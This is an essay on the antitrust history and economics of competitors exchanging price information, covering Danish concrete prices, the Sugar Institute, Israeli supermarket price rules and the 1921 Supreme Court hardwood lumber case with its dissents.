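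Albaek and colleagues looked for other causes of the price increase. Concrete output grew by almost 20 percent in 1994 as construction recovered from a recession. But plants were unlikely to have run short of capacity, because in 1987 the industry had produced over 50 percent more than in 1994 while using only about 41 percent of its capacity. Cement became cheaper, and wages hardly changed.

The evidence still has a serious gap. The authority would not release its earlier price data, and Albaek and colleagues had no prices from regions where it had not intervened, so they had only seven quarterly observations and nothing to compare them with. Comparing the three regions helps a little, because prices rose much less in the two where publication would have been of little use for policing prices: Copenhagen, where the authority sampled only half the plants, and Northern Jutland, where the sampled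 plants were too far apart to compete much.

The three-month delay did not protect buyers in Aarhus. With three sellers and d at 0.99, the detection condition holds for lags of up to 40 months, and before the authority began publishing, a discount might have stayed secret indefinitely. Albaek and colleagues doubted that a trade association could have supplied the same information, because members who give secret discounts also have reason to lie about them. Eddy had relied on customers' boasting to keep his members honest. Albaek and colleagues also cite two studies in which American railroad freight rates rose after Congress required railroads to disclose the terms of individual contracts. The Danish authority stopped publishing in December 1996.

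The Sugar Institute is a closer match for the open-price associations, because its sellers arranged the disclosure themselves. *Rules, Communication and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin 2001) draws on more than 500 pages of notes that Louis Placé, a refinery vice president, took at the Institute's meetings. The fourteen founding refiners, who had nearly all the country's cane sugar refining capacity, did not directly fix a price. They already announced their list prices openly, and rivals often matched a cut within minutes, before any buyer had placed an order. Only a secret discount could win customers, so the Institute set out to expose them. It required open prices and terms and regulated almost every contract term that might hide a concession. For instance, a refiner could favor a customer by invoicing good sugar as water-damaged, so members had to report the details of every sale of damaged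 sugar.

Genesove and Mullin measured the refiners' margin as the list price of refined sugar minus the cost of raw sugar and other variable costs. It averaged about 17 cents per hundred pounds from 1925 to 1927 and about 41 cents from 1928 to 1930, rising from roughly 3 percent of the price to 8 percent. Because refiners had given many secret discounts before the Institute began, the true increase was probably larger. However, the figures have no comparison group, and the margin stayed near 40 cents through 1940 even though the Supreme Court condemned most of the Institute's practices in 1936. A 1934 law restricting imports may explain that, but the evidence against the Institute is still mainly the 1928 increase.

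Placé's notes also describe milder discipline than the permanent price war in the formula. When a refiner cheated, his rivals usually let a single incident pass once he had confessed or blamed his broker. They answered persistent cheating by doing the same thing themselves. When one refiner openly charged the cheap barge rate for shipments by rail, others did too. Members threatened to abandon the rules altogether only in the South, where violations were widespread. The weekly meetings helped them tell cheating from mistakes. In one case, a member accused another of a secret discount, but the two turned out to disagree about who paid for loading a barge.

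The Institute collected the refiners' production and delivery figures but gave members only the totals, and the largest refiners were the least willing to share their sales. Members rarely used market shares as evidence of cheating, preferring direct proof such as an invoice. Genesove and Mullin found only four incidents, in nearly a hundred meetings, in which members drew conclusions from shares or discussed how to adjust them. Aggregated data are not always harmless, however. *Information exchange in cartels* cites a 2004 European Commission case about a cartel whose statistics contained only aggregated figures.

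The Institute could not control sellers outside it. Refined sugar from abroad, mostly from Cuba, rose from 0.5 percent of American consumption in 1926 to nearly 15 percent in 1933, and Coca-Cola, the largest buyer, switched entirely to foreign suppliers. American beet sugar producers, also outside the Institute, gained market share too, but their share varied too much from year to year to attribute the gain to the Institute.

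### When shoppers could compare

Disclosure has lowered prices elsewhere. In November 2014, Israeli ministers signed regulations requiring large food retailers, 19 chains according to the Jewish Press (2014), to post their prices online and update them hourly. In *Price Transparency, Media, and Informative Advertising*, Ater and Rigbi (2023) compared the change in supermarket prices after the rule with the change in a comparison group. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that both groups share, which the Danish study could not do. Prices fell and varied less between stores. An earlier version of the paper (Ater and Rigbi 2019) used several comparison groups and put the fall at 4 to 5 percent, mainly at the more expensive chains.

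Shoppers seldom visited the price-comparison websites, but Ater and Rigbi found that journalists used the data for large price surveys, which discount chains quoted in their advertisements. Discounters could now cite a newspaper to support their claims of low prices, and the more expensive chains had to respond.

Another Israeli rule, aimed even more directly at buyers, required retailers to put up a shelf sign showing a product's lower international price next to their own. *Price Saliency and Fairness* (Ater and Avishay-Rizi, 2022) found that the prices of these products fell by 8 percent on average, and by more where the gap between the two prices had been larger. Competing shops learn almost nothing about each other from such a sign.

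The Danish figures were public too, so public access alone does not explain why prices rose in one country and fell in the other. A more likely explanation is that the two rules gave new information to different people. Supermarkets could already learn a rival's prices by walking through its stores, as Eddy's retailers did, so the Israeli rule mostly informed journalists and shoppers. Danish concrete makers had not known each other's discounts before the figures were published. An Israeli shopper who saw a low price could also go and pay it. A Danish builder who saw that someone had paid little for concrete three months earlier could mention it when bargaining, but nobody had to sell to him at that price.

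### Age, names, access and numbers

The detection lag cannot be shorter than the age of the data. No single age is safe for every trade, because figures three months old are useless for policing a group of several hundred firms but more than recent enough for policing a group of three.

It matters whether the exchanged data identify individual firms, because a group can respond to cheating only if it knows which firm cheated. A total hides each firm's figure when there are many firms, but in a trade with two firms, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. Overgaard and Møllgaard, following Kühn, regard exchanges of aggregated data as largely harmless and exchanges of individual firms' prices and quantities, even past ones, as highly suspect. They would judge exchanges of individual cost and demand data case by case, starting from a presumption in the firms' favor.

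Publishing the information protects buyers only if they can act on it. U.S. airlines used to announce planned fares through computer reservation systems that rivals but not customers could read. An airline could announce an increase and withdraw it if the others did not follow. Overgaard and Møllgaard would ban private exchanges of this kind but generally allow a public announcement that commits a firm to its customers.

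The effect of exchanged information on prices depends on the number of sellers. Reports do the most harm when they let sellers detect rivals' price cuts soon enough to sustain a high price that they could not sustain otherwise. Two filling stations on opposite corners gain nothing from exchanging price reports, because each can read the other's sign. Three concrete makers who bargain privately with builders may gain a great deal. Several hundred sawmills would need almost immediate reports and would still have to deal with every mill that had not joined the exchange.

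## The hardwood case of 1921: why the Court condemned the Plan

The hardwood mills ran the first open-price association to come before the Supreme Court. Many trades had copied the idea by then, so Justice John Clarke described the mills' Plan at length in his majority opinion in *American Column & Lumber Company et al. v. United States* (1921).

The American Hardwood Manufacturers' Association began in December 1918 as a merger of two older associations, one of which already ran a department called the Open Competition Plan. Of the association's 400 members, 365 chose to take part in the Plan. Their 465 mills lay in states from New York to Texas, mostly in the Southwest. They made up about 5 percent of the country's hardwood mills but produced a third of its hardwood, so the average participating mill produced more than nine times as much as the average mill outside the Plan.

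The committee that proposed the Plan told members that once they knew each other's prices, the prices would drift "toward a standard in harmony with market conditions". The association always denied that it meant to agree on prices or output. In a March 1919 report, which the trial judge quoted in *United States v. American Column & Lumber Co* (McCall, 1920), it repeated Eddy's argument that a man who reports last month's sales promises nothing about next month's.

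### What members filed and what they got back

The written rules required each member to file the following.

| What the member filed | How often | What the secretary sent to every member |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of orders taken, with the buyer's name and address and any special terms | Daily | By Saturday of each week, every sale up to the previous Tuesday, with its price and buyer |
| Exact copies of invoices for lumber shipped | Daily | Each Tuesday, every shipment up to the previous Thursday |
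| Output in the past month, by grade and thickness | Monthly | Each member's output |
| Stock on hand, sold and unsold, green (unseasoned) and dry | Monthly | Each member's stock, and the total |
| Price lists | At the start of each month, and whenever a price changed | By the 10th, each member's asking prices; later changes at once |

The association's own inspectors supplied a sixth set of reports. They visited the mills to check how members graded their lumber, so that a member could tell whether a rival's price was for the same quality of wood as his own. Auditors could examine everything a member filed. A member who did not report received no reports, and one who failed to report for twelve days in six months lost his membership in the Plan.

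Almost none of this data was aggregated. A member could see which rival had sold what to whom, and at what price, four to ten days after the sale, a delay close to the eight-day limit that the detection-lag condition gives for a group of 365. The price lists also showed members' current asking prices. Clarke nonetheless accepted that the Plan "on paper" covered only past transactions, and he looked for the problem in what the members had added to it.

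### Meetings, questionnaires and market letters

The rules called for one meeting a month. Members instead divided their southwestern territory into four districts and held 49 meetings between January 31, 1919, and February 19, 1920, or nearly one a week.

Before each meeting, members received a questionnaire with eleven questions. It asked how much hardwood they had produced in the past month, how much they expected to produce in the next two, and whether they expected to shut their mills in the next few months, and for how long. It also asked how they viewed the market over the same period, and why. F. R. Gadd, an experienced lumberman whom the association employed in Memphis as "Manager of Statistics", used the answers to estimate present and future conditions for all members, including those who did not attend.

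The mills' lawyers tried to play this down by telling the Court that on average fewer than half the members answered and fewer than a third usually came to the meetings. They also pointed out that members had produced less than they forecast, which they thought inconsistent with a plan to limit output. That last point proves little, because mills that had agreed to cut back would also have fallen short of their forecasts.

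Gadd was supposed to write a market letter once a month. He soon began putting his forecasts into the weekly sales reports as well, and members received them nineteen times between February 1 and December 6, 1919. They discussed his views at all but one or two of the 49 meetings.

Many of the warnings concerned output. In January 1919 the chairman of a meeting in Cincinnati said that no man was safe in increasing his production. In May, with demand improving, members in Memphis discussed the danger of running mills day and night. A week later Gadd warned in a sales report headed "Stop, Look and Listen" that overproduction would "spell disaster". He reprinted a *Southern Lumberman* editorial that called it criminal folly, and added, "Are we guilty? If so, the warning is timely". At a meeting in Shreveport, Louisiana, soon afterwards, a member said that the pine mills had ruined themselves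 with night work and that he hoped the hardwood mills would not do the same.

Gadd was just as direct about prices. In March, while buyers were holding back orders in the hope of lower prices, he praised the producers for their "stout heart and stiff backbone". Three weeks later he wrote that a lumberman who understood the facts would pay little attention to offers at reduced prices. In April he predicted that values must rise because "our competition in hardwoods is only among ourselves". When he heard in September that some buyers had agreed to purchase only what they needed for sixty days, he told members to use the pause to build up stocks of dry lumber, which he considered as good as gold dollars in the bank.

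McCall also noticed a campaign called "Build Now". In April 1919 Gadd's office urged members to hold meetings in their towns, recruit the local newspapers and persuade people to build houses. Government lawyers conceded that competitors may jointly promote new uses for their product. But McCall read the campaign together with the warnings about output and concluded that the Plan was meant to raise demand while holding down supply.

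### The price increases of 1919

Hardwood sold slowly until the middle of March 1919. The market then strengthened and was very active by July. Over the year, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, the prices of various grades rose by the following amounts:

- oak, from 33.3 to 296 percent;
- gum, from 60 to 343 percent;
- ash, from 55 to 181 percent.

Some gum cost more than four times as much at the end of the year as at the beginning. McCall had put the general increase at 150 to 250 percent in twelve months.

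Clarke conceded that most prices rose in 1919 and that wet weather may have limited logging. He still concluded that the members' united action had "contributed greatly" to the increase, without estimating how much. The mills' lawyers argued that prices rose because the war had left sawmills idle and stocks low, and customers who had postponed buying all came back at once. A Department of Agriculture report of June 1920 attributed the increase to similar causes. The lawyers also claimed that mills outside the Plan, with two-thirds of the country's output, had raised their prices along with the members.

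That last claim is the closest thing in the case to a comparison group, and Clarke did not discuss it. It would not have settled the matter. If the Plan raised its members' prices, some buyers would have turned to outsiders, who could then have charged more too. With rain keeping the outsiders from expanding, a cutback by a third of the trade might have raised prices for everyone. But the rain and the returning customers would have raised prices even without the Plan, and nothing Clarke cited distinguishes between these two explanations.

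He relied more heavily on the members' own letters. In April 1919 Gadd had asked them how the Plan was working. One replied that, just after it had taken an order at a price it thought satisfactory, its first report had let it charge $6 more per thousand feet for a special item in oak. Others said they were getting several dollars more per thousand than before. One wrote that everyone who saw the reports would "bring their prices to the top", and another complained that the Plan had produced a runaway market instead of a stable one.

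Clarke called these letters confessions, but the oak seller admitted only that the mill had unknowingly been charging less than its rivals and raised its price when it found out. The mill could do that without an understanding with anyone. The buyer still paid $6 more, and the Justices disagreed about whether the Sherman Act applied to a price increase of that sort.

### How Clarke inferred an agreement

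The members admitted forming the Plan and doing nearly everything the government described. They denied only the conspiracy, and about fifty of them swore they had never agreed to limit output or stop competing on price. Both sides accepted a hearing on documents and affidavits as final, so nobody cross-examined the members at a full trial. Clarke therefore had to find the agreement in the Plan's own papers.

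Clarke began with how much the members disclosed. A mill that tells its rivals who its customers are and what they pay makes it easier for the rivals to take those customers. He thought that "only the most attractive prospect" could persuade a man to do this, which suggested that each member expected the others not to take advantage.

Frequent reports and meetings also gave the members an easy way to reach agreements and keep to them. Clarke added the condition "if the members desired to make them", so he still had to show that they wanted to.

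The mills' lawyers relied on Eddy's argument about past sales. Clarke answered that the questionnaires had asked about output over the next two months and the market over the next few, and that an expert could turn the answers into a basis for "harmony" on price. The government's lawyers had gone further, arguing that a record of a rival's past prices is a better guide to his conduct than a statement of what he means to charge. They also argued that the Plan would control prices better than an outright agreement, because a member who cut his price could not hide it. Eddy had told manufacturers almost the same thing as a reason to join.

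Clarke used Gadd's letters to prove what the members wanted, which required treating Gadd's words as theirs. Their lawyers objected that a recommendation is not a conspiracy unless the people who receive it promise one another to follow it. Clarke pointed out that the members had put Gadd in charge, had received and discussed what he wrote, and had never complained about it, and he concluded that Gadd spoke for the combination. McCall had reached the same conclusion, reasoning that men who knew and approved of what their employee was doing could not shift the blame to him. The argument is persuasive for the members who regularly attended meetings, but less so for those who seldom came and never sent back a questionnaire.

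The Court attributed Gadd's words to all the Plan's members, so it treated his warnings against overproduction as evidence of a common purpose to keep supply low, and his praise for firmness as evidence of a common purpose to push prices up.

Clarke admitted that the Plan lacked one element of a typical ring, a definite agreement on output and prices, but he thought the members' likely behavior made up for it. Businessmen tend to follow their "most intelligent competitors", a phrase he took from the association's own recruiting material. They also want to make money, and Gadd kept telling them that they would make more by acting in harmony. The reports would make the discovery of any price cut "inevitable and immediate". A member who broke ranks would pay no fine, as he might have in the older rings, but Clarke thought the member had more to fear from losing his good name in the trade and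 from retaliation by powerful rivals.

The remaining step, from purpose to conduct, is the weakest. Clarke said that the effort to restrict output had been "completely realized" and that the members had acted in concert in demanding higher prices. But he named no mill that had cut its output or refused to lower a price because of anything Gadd wrote. The members' lawyers told the Court that the sales reports showed members getting quite different prices for the same grade at the same time, and that some mills were running at full capacity while others ran at less than half. Gadd's own figures, which Clarke quoted, put output at no more than 50 percent of normal in late March and 65 percent for April. The mills might have produced more without the warnings, so these figures do not rule out a conspiracy, but they hardly prove one.

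Government lawyers replied that prices did not have to be uniform, because an agreement to raise them is illegal even if the members end up charging different amounts. Clarke wrote that Section 1 reaches concerted action "to cause, or which in fact does cause" an undue restraint of competition. Under that rule, proof that the members had acted together in order to limit output and raise prices was enough, so the percentages for oak, gum and ash were not strictly necessary.

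He concluded that the Plan was an expanded version of the old "gentlemen's agreement", an unwritten understanding among rivals about what to charge.

### Whether disclosure alone would have been enough

Clarke also wrote that he would have inferred a conspiracy from the facts even if the members had not confessed. "Genuine competitors", he said, do not send their rivals daily reports on the smallest details of their business or let them audit their books. This passage comes close to condemning disclosure itself. But Clarke also said that genuine competitors do not hire an expert to give them all a single "harmonized" forecast, and elsewhere he stressed that the Plan went "much farther" than telling members about stocks, sales and prices.

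Clarke drew the same distinction in answering the members' claim that they were only giving themselves the information grain and cotton traders already had. He noted that reports from the exchanges and the government went to buyers as well as sellers, while the Plan's went only to sellers. The public reports, unlike the Plan's, also came without a commentary urging readers to act together.

If the members had used only the reports, without questionnaires, meetings or Gadd's commentary, they would still have been a group that could easily have made an agreement. But Clarke's only evidence that they had made one would have been his belief that nobody reveals so much to a rival for an innocent reason. The members' lawyers had offered an innocent reason, which was that small mills could not afford the sales staff to follow prices across the country and so knew less than the large buyers they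 bargained with. A court that believed this would probably have allowed the reports alone, although reports that named each seller and went only to sellers would still have been risky.

If Gadd had written his letters and held his meetings without any reports, he would still have been urging the mills to hold back output, and a judge could still have found an unlawful purpose. But no member could have seen who was following his advice, so Clarke's explanation of how the group held together without fines or a signed agreement would have failed.

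The appeals to members over output and price decided the case, and the reports mattered mainly because they made those appeals enforceable. Clarke did not say how he would have ruled on the appeals or the reports alone. He examined the Plan's purpose and its effect on the trade at length, which is closer to the rule of reason than to the per se rule. But he did not mention the Chicago Board of Trade decision, on which the members had relied, or go through the factors Brandeis had listed there.

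He gave little attention to two obstacles to a successful cartel. The members controlled only a third of the country's output, and there were 365 of them. The case that they tried to restrain trade is therefore much stronger than the case that they succeeded.

### The injunction and Holmes's dissent

Clarke drew his distinctions in the opinion, but the order that he upheld made none of them. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Final Decree*, which McCall signed on April 21, 1920, barred the members from making further oral agreements to eliminate competition, and even listed their next regular meetings in Cincinnati, New Orleans, Memphis and Little Rock. It also forbade them to:

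- compile or distribute the monthly stock and production reports, the weekly sales reports, or anything similar;
- discuss at their meetings any prices for hardwood, past or future, whether their own or anyone else's;
- exchange written predictions that high prices would continue or rise;
- circulate arguments for keeping prices up or raising them.

The members had to abandon every association effort that had even a "tendency" to maintain or raise hardwood prices, and to announce that they were doing so.

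The decree banned the reports regardless of who received them or how the members used them. The members' lawyers had argued that reports lawful in themselves could be forbidden only as tools of a conspiracy, and that the decree should therefore have left the members free to exchange them honestly. Clarke affirmed the decree without answering this argument. Disclosure alone was now illegal for these defendants, although Clarke had not said that it was illegal for anyone else.

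Three Justices dissented. Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent takes up barely a page of the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Reports Volume 257* (1922). He did not believe that the Sherman Act "set itself against knowledge". He argued that reports of stocks and prices tend to make prices more equal but not necessarily higher. In his view, a combination restrains trade unreasonably when it tries to override market conditions, and this one was trying to conform to them. He found the decree surprising in a country that valued free speech, and objected that it would keep mills "in the backwoods" ignorant for the benefit of large, centralized buyers. Holmes also agreed with the longer dissent by Louis Brandeis, joined by Joseph McKenna, which argued that the Plan made competition better informed.

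Holmes's picture of the backwoods mill fits some members better than others, because the average member produced much more than the average outsider. He also assumed that the reports were public and that buyers worked just as hard to learn the facts, while Clarke said that the reports went only to sellers. Both views had some basis. The association filed its sales reports with the Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission and the Bureau of Forestry, and sent them to several statistical publications. It was far from concealing them, but it did not mail them every Saturday to the flooring makers who bought the oak.

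By 1933 the government itself wanted the lumber trade to cooperate. The National Industrial Recovery Act, passed that year, let the President approve codes of "fair competition" for whole industries, and he approved one for lumber in August. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Consent Order Modifying Final Injunction* (1934) allowed Gadd and 37 of the companies to do whatever the new code required or permitted.

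## Brandeis's dissent: cooperation as an alternative to consolidation

Holmes's dissent was barely a page long because he agreed with Louis Brandeis, who wrote a longer one for himself and Joseph McKenna. Brandeis conceded to the government that the members had formed a combination, because "cooperation implies combination", and that people can use an innocent plan to restrain trade illegally. But he concluded that the Plan was not by its nature a restraint of trade, and he thought the record "barren of evidence" that the members had used it as one.

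### Restraint and coercion

Brandeis defined restraint broadly. Traders can restrain trade by force, fraud or agreement, through moral or legal obligations, and "through fear or through hope", even without intending to. Friendly advice becomes a restraint when the person giving it is powerful enough to make it "equivalent to command". Anyone who dominates a trade therefore restrains it, however good his motives. If he won that position by combining with others, and the restraint is unreasonable, he has broken the Sherman Act.

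Brandeis found no such power among the hardwood mills. He wrote that nobody claimed they had sought a monopoly, divided territory, wanted uniform prices, or controlled any producer, dealer or consumer by agreement, force or fraud. Each of the 365 firms read the reports and then made its own decisions.

Brandeis understated what the government had alleged. By McCall's summary, the complaint accused the members of conspiring to double and treble their prices, and of circulating printed advice to make oral agreements that would end competition among them. It gave the Plan's slogan as "Co-operation, not Competition, is the Life of Trade". Brandeis was entitled to find these allegations unproved, but he wrote as if the government had never made them. He also overlooked that the committee that designed the Plan had expected prices to settle toward a common standard.

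Clarke thought that business honor, the opinion of colleagues and fear of retaliation by powerful rivals held the members together. Brandeis's own definition of restraint included moral obligation and fear, so the Justices' disagreement was over whether the mills felt these pressures. Clarke inferred the pressure from the Plan's design and named no mill that had given way to it. Brandeis simply declared that there was "clearly no coercion". A mill owner who met the same competitors every month and had to account for his prices in front of them may well have felt some pressure, while one who never attended a meeting or answered a questionnaire probably felt very little.

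Brandeis then conceded that the reports, commentary and meetings might have enabled the mills to get higher prices on average than they otherwise could have. He thought this was lawful, because a combination is illegal for "the coercion thereby effected," not for its effect on the price level.

One of the cases he cited for this rule, *Addyston Pipe*, fits it poorly. The six pipe makers had joined their ring willingly, and the Court ruled against them largely because the ring had raised the price of pipe above what buyers would have paid under competition. The case supports Brandeis only if "coercion" includes taking away those buyers' choice between rival offers. On that reading his rule makes sense, since it lets sellers charge more because they know more, but not because they have stopped competing. However, both kinds of price increase look the same on an invoice, and Brandeis did not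 explain how a judge should tell them apart.

### Whether better information raises prices

Holmes had argued that knowledge makes prices more equal without necessarily raising them. Homer Hoyt, who taught economics at the University of North Carolina, took the same view in *Trade Associations and the Sherman Act* (1922), defending the dissenters soon after the decision. He reasoned that the reports would help an uninformed backwoods mill get more for its lumber, while competition from other informed mills would stop a greedier one from getting too much.

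This would be right if buyers had received the reports too. A seller who learns that he has been charging less than his rivals can raise his price the same day, but one who learns that he has been charging more has no reason to cut his price while his customers keep paying it, as they will if they don't know what others charge. When only sellers receive the reports, low prices therefore rise faster than high ones fall, and the average price goes up without any agreement.

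The members' letters to Gadd fit this pattern. Every specific price change that Clarke quoted from them was an increase. One member wrote that a "friendly rivalry" over who could get the best prices had replaced cut-throat competition. This account is hard to reconcile with Brandeis's statement that competition among the members was "in vigorous operation". However, the letters are not a fair sample, because Gadd had asked for examples of the Plan's benefits and Clarke chose which answers to quote.

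Brandeis also thought that replacing violent fluctuations with stable prices did the public no harm. Promoters of open prices said they only wanted to stabilize the market, but government lawyers had already argued that this meant a steadier price at a higher average. In a falling market, they said, members would be unwilling to undersell associates who could see them do it, so prices would come down slowly. In a rising market, news of each increase would travel quickly and push prices up sooner. The lawyers offered 1919 as proof of the second effect, but the first was never tested because McCall enjoined the Plan in the spring of 1920, before prices collapsed.

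### Rain, demand and the mills outside the Plan

Brandeis concentrated on showing that the mills had tried to saw more lumber, rather than on explaining the whole price increase of 1919. Bad weather and labor conditions had held back production, and mill owners paid heavily for tractors to haul logs out of the forests when rain made the usual methods impossible. They were buying new machinery on an "unprecedented scale", and those with enough logs and equipment ran their mills at night. He left the argument about postponed orders to the members' lawyers.

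The purchases of tractors and machinery are good evidence against a secret agreement to produce less, since a trade that has made one does not usually invest in producing more. But Brandeis did not say how many of the new machines went to the association's members, so the evidence is weaker for them than for the trade as a whole. Mills could also have bought machinery for the long run while holding back output for a season.

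The lawyers also pointed out that the government had produced no buyer to testify that the members kept prices above what supply and demand justified, while important groups of customers had testified in the members' favor. The lack of complaints is weaker evidence than it seems. The committee that designed the Plan had observed that a buyer's chief concern was to pay no more than his competitors paid. If all flooring makers paid more for oak, they could pass the increase on to builders, who were not in court.

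Hoyt thought the case depended on whether the members had the power to raise prices, and he was sure they did not. If mills with 30 percent of the output had asked for more than the market would bear, the mills with the other 70 percent would have flooded it with lumber. Hoyt argued that only a conspiracy of the whole trade could have prevented this, and that the government had not alleged one. By Brandeis's count, members owned only about 470 of the more than 9,000 hardwood mills in the eastern half of the country, so some 8,500 other mills would have had to join such a conspiracy.

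Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on these outsiders. Suppose that the members make 30 percent of the country's hardwood and all cut their output by a tenth, while the outsiders produce the same as before. Supply falls by 3 percent. If the price also rises by 3 percent, each member sells nine-tenths as much lumber at 1.03 times the old price, and saves the cost of sawing the rest. Let the old price be 1 and the cost of the last unit sawn be c. The member's profit on those units rises if

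0.9 × (1.03 − c) > 1 − c,

which requires c to be more than 0.73. A mill in a slow market might well spend 73 cents of every dollar of sales on logs and labor. A mill in late 1919, after oak and gum had doubled or tripled in price, probably did not, so it would have lost money by cutting back.

Whether a cutback is profitable depends on how buyers respond to a shortage. Hoyt remarked that hardwood is only one item in the cost of a building and that builders who are short of it will quickly bid up its price. He meant this as an innocent explanation of the price increase, but such bidding also makes a cutback more profitable. If a 3 percent shortage raises the price by 6 percent, the members gain whenever c is above 0.46.

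Outsiders can undo all this. If they replace half the missing lumber, c must again be above 0.73. If they replace all of it, the price stays where it was and every member loses. So members could have raised prices only when outsiders couldn't expand production, and many outsiders probably couldn't in the wet months of 1919. Brandeis cited the rain to explain low production, but it also weakened the best reason for thinking the Plan was powerless. In a dry year with idle sawmills, Hoyt would almost certainly have been right.

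Hoyt proposed a different test, which was whether Gadd's letters could have kept hardwood prices up in the fall of 1920, when prices in general were dropping by 10 percent a month. He thought they could not have, and he was probably right about this as well. But a group too weak to stop a general collapse in prices can still raise them somewhat during a boom, and Hoyt himself conceded that the association had probably raised prices "to some minor extent".

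### Whether advice to produce less is competition

Brandeis wanted to make "rational competition" possible. He wrote that the Sherman Act neither required rivals to compete blindly nor barred them from getting help in judging what trade facts meant. Market letters and meetings supplied that help. Predictions might turn out wrong, but he found nothing in the Act that limited "freedom of discussion, even among traders".

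Free speech mattered a great deal to Brandeis at the time. He had written strong dissents in two free-expression cases in 1920 (Carrott 1970, notes to *The Supreme Court and American Trade Associations, 1921–1925*). But competitors fix prices by talking to each other, so the freedom to discuss trade cannot cover everything they say. If it did, it would have protected price fixing on cast-iron pipe jobs.

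Gadd's warnings against overproduction were the hardest part of the record for Brandeis. He said that the mills seemed to have ignored them, and that in any case Gadd had urged only "self-restraint", which Congress had not meant to forbid.

Some warnings of this kind belong in a competitive market. When lumber prices are high, a mill owner may add a night shift without knowing that hundreds of others are doing the same. The extra lumber reaches the market all at once, the price collapses, and none of the owners can sell at a profit. An owner who learns of the others' plans may decide independently, in his own interest, to skip the night shift, and buyers lose only lumber that he would have sold below cost. The chairman in Cincinnati made this argument when he told members that anyone who increased production would suffer when the demand failed to appear.

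Gadd often asked instead for restraint by the members as a group. He reprinted a *Southern Lumberman* editorial that told the lumbermen that they could seize an era of prosperity or throw it away, and that the choice was "up to the sawmill men themselves". Only the group could make that choice. The average member produced less than a tenth of 1 percent of the country's hardwood, so its own night shift had no visible effect on the price. If demand was strong, an owner who considered only his own profit would run the mill all night and hope that the others did not. He had reason to hold back only if he believed that the others would too.

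Brandeis came close to admitting this. He explained that the warnings were meant to make mill owners curb their greed, "lest both they and others suffer" from overproduction. A mill owner who saws less lumber to spare his rivals from low prices is not competing with them. Brandeis could still say that the members had never agreed to cut production and that most of them ignored the warnings. This factual defense is better than calling the advice harmless.

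Even Hoyt thought the letters were a mistake. He doubted that they had influenced anyone but believed that the "inept letters" had prejudiced the Court, and that it might have decided differently if Gadd had confined himself to prices and production.

### Whether buyers could see the reports

Brandeis wrote that the members kept no information secret "from any producer, any buyer or the public". They had filed copies of their reports with the government since the Plan began in 1917. Their district meetings were open to the public, and some of the dealers and consumers they invited took part.

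Clarke answered that the meetings were "nominally open" and that the reports went only to sellers. He was describing who was sent the reports, while Brandeis was describing whether a buyer who looked for them could see them.

The difference mattered because the information went stale quickly. Members received a list of named sales every week. A buyer would have had to ask a government office for a copy, attend a meeting, or wait for one of the statistical publications that received the reports to print something useful. Hoyt, who sided with Brandeis, conceded that members did not publish the information to buyers or the general public. He excused them by arguing that sellers had no quick way to do so and no duty to do it. But a secretary who could mail every sale to 365 firms by Saturday could also have mailed a list to any customer who wanted to subscribe.

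The Plan was also never meant to inform buyers. Its founding committee wanted members to rely on frank statements from competitors instead of the "frequently misleading and colored statements of the buyer". Eddy's farmer, who invented lumber quotations, was that kind of buyer. The committee had a fair grievance, since a seller who cannot check a buyer's story is at a disadvantage, but its remedy gave the advantage to the seller.

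The members filed their reports with prosecutors, so they either believed they were within the law or wanted to look as if they did. They seem less confident in some of their other papers. According to the complaint, one sales report included a suggestion that the government would not prosecute the Plan and a statement that the Sherman Act ought to be repealed.

Full public access would have strengthened Brandeis's argument but not proved it. When the Danish authority published concrete prices to everyone, average prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, but the sharpest rise came around Aarhus, which had only three sellers. Several hundred hardwood mills, with thousands of others nearby, would have had far more trouble using public reports to raise prices, and buyers could have used the same reports to find the mill with the lowest prices.

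### Scattered mills and informed dealers

Most hardwood mills stood near the forests, far from cities and the main markets. For grain, cotton, coal and oil, the government regularly published figures on production, consumption and stocks, and boards of trade announced prices, sometimes sale by sale. Nobody did this for hardwood. Brandeis argued that dealers in the large centers could therefore exploit isolated mills, and that large lumber companies with their own statistical bureaus had an advantage over small ones. He believed this lack of information also harmed the public, because it caused violent price swings and rewarded "gambling and piracy" over skill.

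This is the most persuasive part of the dissent. Mills that don't know how much lumber the trade has in stock plan their output badly, and their customers eventually pay for the waste. A small mill that can't afford a sales staff may sell out or close even though it saws lumber as cheaply as a large one, leaving buyers with fewer suppliers. Brandeis had made a similar point in 1918 about farmers who sold grain without knowing what it was worth.

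The parallel is imperfect because the farmers in the Chicago case were selling to the traders who had made the rule, while the Plan informed the sellers who had made it. Many hardwood buyers were surely better informed than a backwoods sawmill, but it is much less clear that they were better informed than the average member, whose output was many times that of the average nonmember. The smallest mills, whose ignorance troubled Brandeis most, generally did not belong to the Plan.

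Brandeis's argument also justified sharing less information than he defended. He wrote that it could not be against the public interest to distribute knowledge of trade facts, "however detailed". But a mill owner needed only totals to plan his output, and only the going rate for each grade of oak in his region to set a fair price. Although the names of sellers and buyers would help him compete for a rival's customers, they would also help him notice that a rival had cut his price, which might stop the competition.

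A public reporting service would have met the need more safely. If the Bureau of Forestry had collected the figures and published them by grade and region, even the smallest mills and furniture makers could have seen the same figures. Brandeis noted that no official body did this, which explains why the mills did it themselves.

### The warning about mergers

Brandeis ended his dissent with his best-known argument, which contrasted the ruling with two earlier decisions. The Court had allowed one corporation to control half of the country's steel industry in *United States Steel*, and another to control practically all of its industry in *United Shoe Machinery*. Now it had forbidden 365 independent firms with a third of the country's hardwood production to exchange information. He asked whether these firms, "frustrated in their efforts to rationalize competition", might enter "the inviting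 field of consolidation", and whether the result might be a trust powerful enough to dominate its competitors, customers, employees and much of the community.

The members' lawyers pointed out that U.S. Steel had brought together 180 independent companies. The Justices had let the company stand, even though they accepted that its founders meant to monopolize the trade, because it had never had the power to control prices by itself. Hoyt thought the Court should have applied the same test to the hardwood mills. If U.S. Steel's half of its industry was too little to control prices, the mills' third was certainly too little.

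A judge could still have had a reason to treat consolidation and cooperation differently. Companies that merge may close their worst plants, buy materials more cheaply and run their best machinery at full capacity, and these savings may benefit buyers even if competition weakens. Competitors who cooperate only on prices keep their old plants and costs, so buyers get nothing in exchange. But the members of the Plan could claim some savings from better planning, and a judge who counted the savings from mergers would have had to count these too.

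The inconsistency between the two rulings also does not show which one is wrong. The Court could have resolved it by breaking up U.S. Steel, and Brandeis's distaste for large corporations suggests he would not have minded. His argument persuades only someone who accepts that the steel ruling would stand.

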